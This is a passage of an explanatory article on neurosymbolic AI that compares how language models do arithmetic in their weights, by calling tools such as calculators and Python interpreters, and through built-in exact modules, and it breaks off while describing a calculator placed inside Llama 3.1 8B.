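# Combining neural pattern recognition with symbolic reasoning, and whether calling tools is enough

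## What System 1, System 2 and tool calls mean

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to discrete symbols such as digits or logical statements. The large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and many of them now use symbolic programs as tools. The model writes a request for a calculator or a proof checker, other software carries out the request, and the result comes back as text. Researchers disagree about whether this achieves the combination of intuition and logic that the field has wanted for decades or is a workaround that leaves the network as unreliable as before. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, in Scientific American, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks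 alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought symbolic AI would have to supply a good part of what was missing.

### How a program and a network reach an answer

To multiply 4,817 by 2,936 on paper, a person multiplies 4,817 by each digit of the second number in turn, writes down 28,902, 144,510, 4,335,300 and 9,634,000, and adds them to get 14,142,712. A calculator does the equivalent in binary. The rules are the same for every pair of numbers, so they work even if nobody has multiplied these two before. This is symbolic reasoning, and its answer is correct if the rules and the input are correct.

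A language model has no such rules written into it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short runs of digits. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions better match real text. The resulting network does neural pattern recognition, which means it maps an input to a likely output by learned similarity, without explicit rules.

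"Similarity" may suggest a giant table of remembered sums, and the reality is odder than that. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's earlier models, when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. (Asked how it got there, the model describes carrying the one, as a schoolbook would.)

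Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds numbers in yet another way. According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, it represents a number as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks with different numbers of hours. The circles track the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 6 and 8, the network adds the remainders separately on each circle. The first gives 0 + 0 = 0, the second gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the third gives 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. Together the positions identify 14. The same circuit handles "six months after August" by computing 8 + 6. When Goodfire's researchers changed the positions, the month in the answer changed, which is good evidence that the network uses them. However, they had to move the positions far beyond their natural values, and they acknowledge that their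 explanation is incomplete.

So the models do compute, but imprecisely. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models, with no tools and only ten tokens for each reply. That left no room for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%. Wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. Those from one of the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were off by 1.1% on average. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. One would expect this of a network that tracks whether a digit is odd or even but loses its exact value. Bolton and colleagues suggest this explanation, but the Llama and Gemma models they tested showed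 no such pattern.

Arithmetic gets harder for models as numbers get longer, and much faster for multiplication than for addition. Adding two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n* steps of carrying, while multiplying them takes on the order of *n*² partial products. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a diagnostic study of algebra errors, argues that the interactions among these products exceed the network's capacity to attend to them all, and it builds its hardest arithmetic tests on this quadratic growth. Multiplying 4,817 × 2,936 takes sixteen single-digit products, and the middle columns collect the most of them. The middle digits are also where models fail most, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), which adds that models do better on the first digit of a product than on the last. A schoolchild would find the last digit easiest, since here it depends only on 7 ×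 6. The first digit depends on the product's rough size, which networks are good at estimating.

Bigger models can multiply larger numbers correctly, but they still have a limit. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to multiply pairs of numbers and reply with only the answer. It got every product right up to 126 × 126, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

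Symbolic programs have the opposite weakness. They are exact about whatever someone has stated exactly, but most everyday knowledge is hard to state that way. The standard cautionary example is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down as formal rules, and which now holds more than 25 million of them. One rule is that people love their children, but some people do not. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, quoted by Scientific American, thinks the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea." Symbolic programs can also face too many possibilities to search. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so even a program that has the complete rules cannot search them all.

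### The two systems, in people and in machines

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms System 1 and System 2 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick, automatic and largely unconscious, while System 2 is slow, takes effort and proceeds by steps. Someone who glances at 4,817 × 2,936 uses System 1 to recognise a multiplication with an answer in the millions, but needs System 2 to work out that the answer is 14,142,712. Practice can move some tasks from System 2 to System 1, according to the summary of the theory in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025), but others, including complex arithmetic, always need System 2.

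System 1 and System 2 are descriptions of human thinking, and psychologists dispute them even for humans. Kahneman himself called them fictitious characters, a shorthand for two styles of processing that don't correspond to two parts of the brain. Some critics doubt the division altogether. They argue that the traits assigned to each system often don't occur together, so a mental process can be fast but deliberate, or slow but unconscious. Defenders reply that whether a task uses working memory is still one real difference between the two styles.

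AI researchers borrowed the vocabulary anyway, because it seemed to fit the two traditions neatly. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, equate neural networks with System 1 and symbolic reasoning with System 2. Fabiano and colleagues are more careful and write only that rule-based techniques "resemble" slow thinking and data-driven ones "mimic" fast thinking.

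They also built the analogy into a working system, SOFAI (short for Slow and Fast AI). A fast solver always answers first, drawing on past cases, and attaches a confidence score. A separate controller then compares the answer with a quality threshold, taking account of that score and the solver's record. If the answer falls short and there is time, the controller can start a slow solver. Where a roughly correct answer would do, it first weighs the likely gain against the extra effort. On a test of finding routes across grids with hidden penalties, the combined system had an average penalty of 156 per route, against 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast one, and it took less than half the slow solver's time. The slow solver in this test was a mathematical model of how people choose between options, not a logic prover. For a second test, on planning problems, they used symbolic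 planners.

The analogy is also loose because slow thinking and rule-following go together in people but can occur separately in machines, which causes confusion throughout the debate. A calculator follows rules perfectly in microseconds, without anything like effort. A language model that writes out a long chain of thought is slow and works step by step, but it predicts each step by pattern recognition. Whether such a model has a System 2 depends on whether one defines System 2 by slow, step-by-step work or by rule-following.

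### One tool call, step by step

SOFAI has a separate controller that determines when the slow solver runs. A language model with tools usually doesn't, so the network that writes the answer also determines when to call a tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, both guides for programmers, describe nearly the same sequence of steps for a tool call. Suppose a user types "What is 4,817 × 2,936?" into an application that offers the model a calculator.

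1. The application sends the model the question together with a description of the calculator: its name, its purpose and the form its input must take. This too reaches the network as text, in a format familiar from its training.
2. The network starts to generate. The most probable next tokens turn out to be the opening of a tool call, followed by the expression 4817 * 2936.
3. Generation pauses. The model's output carries a flag showing that it stopped for a tool.
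4. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, reads the expression, runs the calculator and receives 14142712. The network plays no part in this.
5. The harness inserts the result into the conversation as text and sends the whole exchange back to the model.
6. Generation resumes. With 14142712 now among the tokens it is conditioned on, the network's likeliest continuation is a sentence giving the product as 14,142,712.

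If the task needs more calls, the harness repeats the loop until the model produces a final answer. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the application receives only the outcome. Either way, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives the calculator's description and result, but not its code. The call doesn't change the weights either, so without the calculator the network is as bad at long multiplication as before. Leaving a computation to an outside program in this way is called delegation.

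The network has to do three jobs without the calculator's help. The first is to produce a call at all. Sato points out that a model with a calculator may still multiply small numbers itself and get the answer wrong.

The model also has to write the right expression, which is trivial when the user has typed the sum but much less so when the sum has to be worked out from a story. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows a model attempting a problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold ones from a grocery. The model subtracted the 6 instead of adding them and got 62, when the right answer is 74. Its arithmetic was correct, so a calculator given 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 would also have returned 62.

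Finally, the network has to use the result. The result comes back as ordinary text, and nothing forces the next tokens to agree with it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls both the choice of tool and the handling of results "often brittle".

### Where tool use came from

Program-aided language models (PAL), described in a paper by Gao and colleagues, was one of two early projects that set the pattern. It needed no new training. The prompt gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few worked examples with each reasoning step written as a line of Python. Codex then wrote a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter ran it. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, this method got 72.0% of answers right, compared with 65.6% when Codex wrote its chain of thought in plain English.

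A more informative test replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with plain chain of thought, while PAL kept 61.2%. Large numbers might have disrupted the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, so the paper compared 25 pairs of answers to the same question with small and large numbers. In 16 of them, the reasoning was nearly identical. So the model mostly chose the right calculation but could not carry it out, which is the case that delegation suits.

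PAL also shows a clear division of labour between the network and Python. One question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, tables, fridges and other items, and asks how many vegetables there are. The network picks out the vegetables, which would be impractical to do with hand-written rules, and Python adds up the numbers. On such questions PAL scored 96.7%, against 73.0% for chain of thought.

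PAL required the model to use the interpreter. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn for itself when a tool was worth calling. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, insert candidate calls into ordinary web text. They ran every call and measured how well the model predicted the words that followed. Let *L*⁺ be its prediction error when it sees the call and the result, and *L*⁻ its error without the result (with no call, or with the call alone, whichever is lower). They kept a call only if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ exceeded a set threshold, meaning that the result had made the next words easier to predict. They then trained the model further on the texts with the calls they had kept.

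One call that scored too low to pass the filter came from a medical text about 85 patients, or 23% of a group. It divided 85 by 23 and got 3.70, which is correct but meaningless. Overall, the filter kept only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

After training, the software paused generation whenever the model wrote the symbol that precedes a result, fetched the result and let the model continue. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is some 25 times larger. With calls switched off, Toolformer scored only 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator.

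How far the model had learned when to call a tool is less clear. Schick and colleagues had the software start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, whereas normal generation requires it to be the most likely. On a test of completing factual statements, the model called a tool for 98.1% of the questions under the looser rule and 40.3% under normal generation. Toolformer could make only one call per question and could not feed one tool's output into another. Today's tool-calling loop has removed both limits, and the companies now train their models on tool use directly.

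### Kautz's classes

Tool calls are one of many ways to combine a neural network with a symbolic program. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted these combinations into six classes, and most later discussions start from his list.

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go in and symbols come out, and a network does everything in between | GPT-3 and other plain language models |
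| A symbolic program runs the show and calls a network when it needs a judgement | AlphaGo, where a search through Go moves calls networks that evaluate positions |
| A pipeline: a network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons over them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
| A symbolic program produces training data, and a network learns from it | A network trained on problems that computer algebra software has solved |
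| Rules shape the network itself | Logic Tensor Networks, which give logical statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1 |
| A symbolic engine works inside a neural one | Networks by Artur d'Avila Garcez, Luís Lamb and Dov Gabbay that carry out modal and temporal logic |

Kautz writes the second class as Symbolic[Neuro] and the last as Neuro[Symbolic], where the brackets mark the inner part. A language model that pauses mid-answer to run a calculator looks like the last class, since the network is in control and calls the exact engine. But the calculator remains a separate program that exchanges only text with the network. Chiatti and colleagues, seventeen researchers from the neurosymbolic field, place tool use partway along a scale from implicit to formal reasoning. Kautz goes further and considers tool-calling models neurosymbolic already, a view others share. His page at the University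 of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* project lists a 2025 article titled "Tools Are All You Need".

Some researchers accept that the calculator is exact but object that the network still can't do the calculation itself. Others think logic was never the problem, and that language models lack System 1, the immediate grasp of a situation that tells a person which sum is worth doing. We therefore need to ask whether a tool supplies the exact reasoning that a network lacks, and whether it also supplies the intuition that, on the second view, a language model lacks.

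## The view that a model calling tools already combines the two

People who hold this view don't mind that a language model can't reliably multiply 4,817 by 2,936 on its own, as long as it can with a calculator. They think AI already combines neural pattern recognition with symbolic reasoning, and the remaining work is to build better tools and train models to use them well.

### Kautz, Marcus and Wolfram

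Kautz sums up the position in the title "Tools Are All You Need", a play on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's language models. His project at the University of Virginia aims to give language models "the ability to use formal reasoning tools". The logic stays in separate programs that the network learns to operate.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, reaches a similar conclusion in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). For thirty years he has argued that neural networks learn well but generalise badly, that symbolic systems do the reverse, and that AI therefore needs both. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, mocked such hybrids in 2018 and credited recent progress to data rather than to "people putting programs inside".

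Marcus argues that the companies then added programs to their systems. In 2023 OpenAI released Code Interpreter, which lets a model write and run Python, and OpenAI's later model o3 also uses it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, the model scored much higher with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while extra computing power for training brought smaller and smaller gains.

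In April 2026 Marcus found a new example in the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to his article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the centre of the program is a 3,167-line file called print.ts. Much of it is one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points, nested twelve levels deep, inside a loop that follows fixed rules. Marcus concludes that Anthropic didn't trust a language model to match patterns where mistakes matter. He calls the symbolic part "a mess", but credits Claude Code's quality to this hybrid design rather than to scale. The harness does contain a lot of rules, but measuring how much they contribute would take a comparison of the same network in different harnesses, which Marcus doesn't offer.

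Stephen Wolfram makes this case for a tool his company sells. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026), he argued that language models are broad and often human-like but imprecise, and so need one equally broad tool that computes precisely. His company has spent about forty years on such a tool, the Wolfram Language, which combines algorithms and data so that a program can compute answers about the world. He calls his method computation-augmented generation. Other systems insert passages from existing documents into a model's input, whereas his inserts results that it computes on the spot. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives an example from his earlier ChatGPT extension. Asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, ChatGPT alone might produce a wrong figure, but the extension turns the question into a query that Wolfram's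 software can answer. Wolfram expects tighter integration to work better, eventually including the way companies train their models, so he doesn't regard today's tool call as the final form.

### Why running the code matters

In the early system PAL, a model wrote its reasoning in Python instead of English and a separate program ran the code, so either change could have raised the scores. To separate the two effects, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had six models answer 1,113 problems in three ways. The problems came from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. Under "English", the model reasoned in words and could not use code. Under "simulated code", it wrote a Python program and then worked out in text what the program would return. Under "executed code", a Python interpreter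 ran that same program.

| Models | English | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six smaller or older models, full test | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, 350 problems | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same 350 problems | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

For the six models, writing code without running it made no measurable difference. Nearly all the gain came from the interpreter.

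Execution beats simulation by P(*C*) × *e* − P(not *C*) × *r*, where *C* is the event that the program gives the right answer when run, *e* is the chance that the model goes wrong when it simulates a correct program, and *r* is the chance that it reaches the right answer anyway when the program is faulty. In the experiment, the models wrongly simulated a correct program in 33.1% of cases and reached the right answer despite a faulty program in 1.6%, which accounts for the gap of 31.5 points.

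Tong and colleagues also prove a theorem about the other comparison, between English and code that isn't run. They represent a written solution as numbers in two parts, a core *B* that determines the answer and surface detail *U*, such as variable names or turns of phrase, that doesn't. They treat English as having all the surface variation of code plus some extra, η, so *U*(English) = *U*(code) + η. The right answer is a linear function of *B* plus random noise ε. The theorem requires *U*(code), η and ε each to average zero, given everything before it in the order *B*, *U*(code), η, ε. Under these conditions, any linear rule for predicting the answer has an expected squared error on code no greater than on English. If the rule gives the surface details weights *v*, its expected squared error is higher on English by the average of (*v* · η)², which can't be negative.

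The argument depends mostly on its conditions, which stipulate that the extra wording of English never carries information about the answer. It also concerns linear rules, and language models aren't linear rules. Tong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add an experiment. They had models translate programs back into English explanations, then compared how well models answered using these and using explanations originally written in English. The difference wasn't statistically significant. In a further test with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translated explanations did worse at every setting, by 13.3 points when the translator saw no examples and by 4.5 points when it saw ten. Some of the shortfall therefore came from bad translation, but English may also carry a little information that code leaves out.

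The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a class of hard optimisation problems that includes finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, execution raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%. On 68 problems in sorting, scheduling and geometry, the models solved none under any condition. About 70% of the executed programs that failed ran to the end and returned a wrong answer, because the interpreter had correctly run a program that the model had written incorrectly.

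The results for newer models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 gained about 13 points from execution, much less than the older models, although the smaller set of problems makes the comparison rough. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are based on 330 answers in English, 158 with simulated code and only 138 with executed code, so we can't tell from them whether running the code helped.

### What a text-only model can't do

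Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that tools give a model abilities it couldn't acquire by training on text alone. They start from an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. According to the theorem, this training can raise the probability of outputs the model could already produce, but an output with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

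One of their proofs uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns *m* random bits for each new input and repeats them if it receives the same input again. A model that can call the box gets the bits exactly, while a model without it has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The tool-using model therefore has a real chance of producing some correct outputs that the text-only model will almost never produce. This result is not very informative about calculators, because a model can in principle do long multiplication in text, but no amount of reasoning can work out a random function.

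Lin and Xu's other theorem, which is about length, is more useful. A program can check ten million numbers with a loop of a few dozen tokens, while a model working in text has to write out ten million checks. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible if the model can carry it out within a fixed token budget. For any budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits but the written-out checks don't. The tool-using model can also answer without calling the tool, so in theory it can still use every strategy the text-only model can.

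But the theorem counts only tokens, not the interpreter's running time, and nearly 9% of the failed programs in Tong and colleagues' experiment ran out of time. The theorem also concerns strategies rather than answers. A text-only model can't add the first ten million whole numbers one at a time, but it can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000.

### Gains on competition mathematics

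The cleanest comparison of one model with and without code is in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model built for mathematics, averaged 27.3% accuracy across five sets of problems when it reasoned only in text and 40.2% when it could run Python. The gain was small on the set where it already did well (75.0% to 78.8%) and large on Olympiad-level problems (3.4% to 18.4%). Bai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model from the same family to use code. That model averaged 52.4%, compared with 39.3% for the best text-only model in the comparison, which was also trained by reinforcement learning.

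At this size, a model can also improve by reasoning at length in text. On the three hardest sets, a text-only model trained to do this scored 44.7%, ahead of the code-using model's 34.4%. However, it needed an average of 13,831 tokens per answer, compared with 1,726 for the code-using model, so the interpreter did replace a great deal of written reasoning.

Code helped a lot in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, even after the training. Bai and colleagues explain that geometry problems depend on setting up the right spatial picture at the start, and precise calculation helps little if that picture is wrong. Their error counts fit this explanation. The trained model gave 615 wrong answers on two years of a US high-school competition, and in 36% of them every piece of code had run without an error. An interpreter can't detect that a program which runs correctly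 is solving the wrong problem. Crashes were sometimes useful, because the model could use the error message to revise its code. About 39% of the correct answers contained at least one failed run.

Lin and Xu asked whether tools help only with computational problems. They trained Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, to use Python, and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 of the hardest problems from a collection of Olympiad mathematics. It solved problems that the text-only model never solved, amounting to 15.4% of the set, and failed on another 1.8% that the text-only model had solved. Lin and Xu label only the tool-using model as trained, so training may account for part of the gain. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem depended on standard computation or on insight. Even on the most abstract problems, the model with Python was ahead by about 9%.

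Lin and Xu give an example of an interpreter helping with an abstract problem. The model worked out from a simple case that a certain constant might be √3, used code to test that value numerically in other cases, and turned to an algebraic proof when the tests agreed. Lin and Xu describe this as thinking with tools, in contrast to using code only for a calculation at the end. But they also adjusted the training so that the model made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and averaged 3.3 rounds of code per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy did not change, which makes their description less impressive.

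### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about what models can do without tools uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's game. The puzzle has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. A simple recursive procedure solves it by moving every disk except the largest to the spare peg, moving the largest, and then moving the rest on top of it. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 255 for eight.

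*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles like this. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code. Marcus reported in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disk puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. The researchers then put the complete recursive procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same point. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that, judging by the models' written reasoning, their process "is not logical and intelligent".

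*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) answers that the test measured the ability to write out long lists. It reports that when the prompt asked for a Lua function that prints the solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models reached very high accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. It adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in Hanoi takes almost no thought, while some puzzles with shorter solutions require search. These tests were preliminary, and the models may have remembered the function rather than worked it out, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web.

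The objection about length is right for fifteen disks, where the solution has 32,767 moves and a limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two per move. It is much weaker for eight disks, where the same limit allows about 250 tokens for each of the 255 moves. A model would run short there only if it repeated itself a great deal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) does describe a format that requires such repetition, with the full sequence of moves given at every step, so the token count grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. Occasional slips don't explain the collapse either. If Claude had made errors at a constant rate per move, a success rate just under 80% on 127 moves would imply about 60% on 255. Part of the answer may be that models stopped early. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that outputs in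 the original results become shorter and less complete once the puzzles pass a certain size.

In another, broader follow-up on tools, Song, Yue and Zhang tested three language models and their reasoning counterparts, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They gave the models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad to use on Apple's own benchmark. Marcus accepts that models such as o3 do much better on Hanoi when they run code, and counts this as evidence for his side. He also concedes that many people fail with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers for exactly this sort of task, and that a good AI system should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

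The two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. The models could write the procedure as a program but couldn't carry it out for 255 moves in text. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 kinds of task, as one would expect if delegating the execution to a tool is the right remedy for this particular weakness.

### How much the word "neurosymbolic" covers

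Critics object that if a language model with Python is neurosymbolic, the term applies to almost any software with a neural network in it, because all software follows rules. Long chains of IF-THEN conditions, like those in Claude Code, are also common in web browsers and payroll programs. Some critics add that Marcus used to call language models the wrong approach and now claims victory for the much weaker idea that they work better with a code interpreter.

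Marcus has a reasonable reply to the second charge. In 2018 he wrote that the field should keep deep learning as "one tool among many", and he has called for hybrids throughout. When someone asked him on X why he saw the labs' use of harnesses and tools as a failure, he replied that he didn't. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who considers a language model with a code interpreter "obviously" neurosymbolic, as AlphaGo was. But his 2025 essay argues for much more integration than a "mere bolt-on". He points out that the network still writes the code, and does so by similarity to its training examples, so its programs for unfamiliar problems tend to be faulty. He therefore agrees with Kautz that these systems are neurosymbolic, but he would not say that tools are all you need.

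Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" and include any method that supports a neural network with a reasoning mechanism. In a footnote they ask whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, but leave the question open. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It finds the answer once the model has stated the problem, whereas an interpreter carries out whatever steps the model has written, sensible or not. The distinction is less clear in practice because a Python program can call a solver. The interpreter in Tong and colleagues' experiment came with a library for solving optimisation problems, the type of task on which execution helped most.

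Whether to call a chatbot with Python neurosymbolic is a matter of definition, which no experiment can settle. The term applies under the broad definition that Kautz, Chollet, and Belle and Marcus share. A narrower definition would exclude the chatbot without changing how well it works. The factual disagreements remain under either definition, including one about the cause of recent progress. Marcus credits the symbolic parts, but GPT-5.4 working in English, with no interpreter, scored more than twice as high as older models did in the same condition. The problem sets were different, but the gap is large enough that symbolic tools are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

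The other disagreement is about how much a tool can fix. There is strong evidence that an interpreter reliably removes errors of execution, but it doesn't remove errors in choosing what to compute. Belle and Marcus argue that tool-using models get mixed results because they often lack the common sense to turn a word problem into the right calculation, and because they don't reliably understand how to use their tools. Bai and colleagues' geometry results and Tong and colleagues' wrong programs both point to the first reason.

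Even when the tool works perfectly, people disagree about whether to judge the whole system or only the network. A correct fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi solution will satisfy someone judging the system, whether the network or the tool produced the moves. Someone judging the network will object that it could not follow the eight-disk procedure in its prompt.

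## The view that exact computation must happen inside the network

People who judge the network on its own think that delegating computation to a tool hides a defect in the network without fixing it. They want in-weight execution, in which the network's own layers carry out an exact computation without an outside program. Since 2025 researchers have built several networks that do this, and their results can be compared with those of an ordinary tool call.

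### The case against delegation

Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, an article for the AI company Percepta, compares tool use with flight. Building aeroplanes didn't enable humans to fly, because the aeroplane does the flying. Similarly, Tzamos argues, a language model that sends its sums to a Python interpreter can describe an algorithm but can't carry out the steps itself. Tzamos makes the same objection to harnesses that store a model's intermediate results and call it repeatedly on small parts of a task.

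Tzamos also claims that "a system that cannot compute cannot truly internalize what computation is," which would matter even if calling a tool always gave the right answer. If that is right, a model that always delegates computation should also be worse at deciding what to compute, and an interpreter can't help with that. One way to test the claim is to check whether building exact arithmetic into a model's weights improves its reasoning as well as its arithmetic.

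Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) calls the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out "computational split-brain syndrome", after patients who can describe an action but can't perform it. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and gave the difference as 0.21. Asked how to compare decimals, it explained a correct method using the same two numbers and concluded that 9.90 was larger. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same mistake and justified it by citing software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

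Zhang's explanation depends on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Zhang argues that training blends all the uses of a symbol into one representation, so the network never cleanly separates the decimal 9.11 from the version number 9.11. The feed-forward layers then have to compute the result, and Zhang argues that no setting of their weights can do this exactly. Zhang also argues that training a network to predict the next token doesn't connect how it describes a method with how it uses that method. Zhang therefore expects larger models to have the same problem, and thinks tools help only if a model can recognize when to use them.

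The examples are good evidence of a gap, but the explanation for it is weaker. Zhang's evidence that description and execution take separate routes comes from t-SNE, a technique that plots long lists of numbers in two dimensions. Zhang acknowledges that t-SNE may miss relevant structure. The claim about feed-forward layers is false for numbers of a fixed size, because people have calculated weights that do exact arithmetic on them.

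### Zero-error horizons

High average accuracy can hide errors on small problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gets 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but it isn't reliable on every product of two numbers in the forties. Sato therefore measures the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers, so GPT-5.2, which first went wrong at 127 × 82, had a horizon of 126.

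GPT-5.2's horizons on other simple tasks were much shorter. It could tell whether a string of up to four binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, but it called the number of 1s in 11000 odd. It also judged a string of eleven parentheses to be balanced, which is impossible for an odd number of parentheses. In January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 that writes a chain of thought often made the same mistake.

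The horizon grows with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family it was 0 for the model with 0.5 billion weights, 22 for 7 billion and 42 for 72 billion. Accuracy on a product was correlated with frequency counts from a large collection of web text in the smallest model (0.27), but hardly at all in the largest (0.04). Sato interprets this as a shift from remembering products to calculating them. Larger models therefore improve more than Zhang's argument suggests, though 126 is still a very low limit for a procedure that works on numbers of any length.

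The measure is deliberately strict, so one error on a small problem can cut a horizon from 100 to 9. Rewording the question raised one Qwen model's horizon from 26 to 43. Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have an infinite horizon, but only if it calls the calculator every time and uses the result correctly.

### Weights that follow exact rules

Many feed-forward layers use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For any whole number *t*, ReLU(*t* + 1) − ReLU(*t*) equals 1 if *t* is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For *t* = 4 it gives 5 − 4 = 1, and for *t* = −3 it gives 0 − 0 = 0. Two units can therefore make an exact yes-or-no decision, and many such decisions can be combined to build a calculator.

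The network in *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) subtracts binary numbers this way in a single layer, with three pairs of units for each binary digit. The result was correct for all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. The network has eight layers and works as a small computer with 22 kinds of instruction. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the input for the next pass. It can run a Sudoku solver and the game Snake. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) had described the same general scheme, with the program and its data supplied as input.

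Turkcan worked out Loom's weights mathematically instead of training them. Transformers can therefore follow exact rules, but the harder problem is getting such rules into a model that also understands language.

### A calculator between two layers

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, placed a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B. Their Integrated Gated Calculator sits near the start of the network, just after layer 1. Given the question "What is 324 times 87332?", it works like this:

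1. The module waits until the question is complete, since before then it could only guess which sum to do.
2. A small trained network uses attention to find the tokens that describe the sum. For each digit of each number, it outputs a probability for every possible value. It does the same for the operation.
3. The calculator takes the most probable digits and operation and computes 28,295,568 by ordinary integer arithmetic, on the same graphics chip that runs the model.
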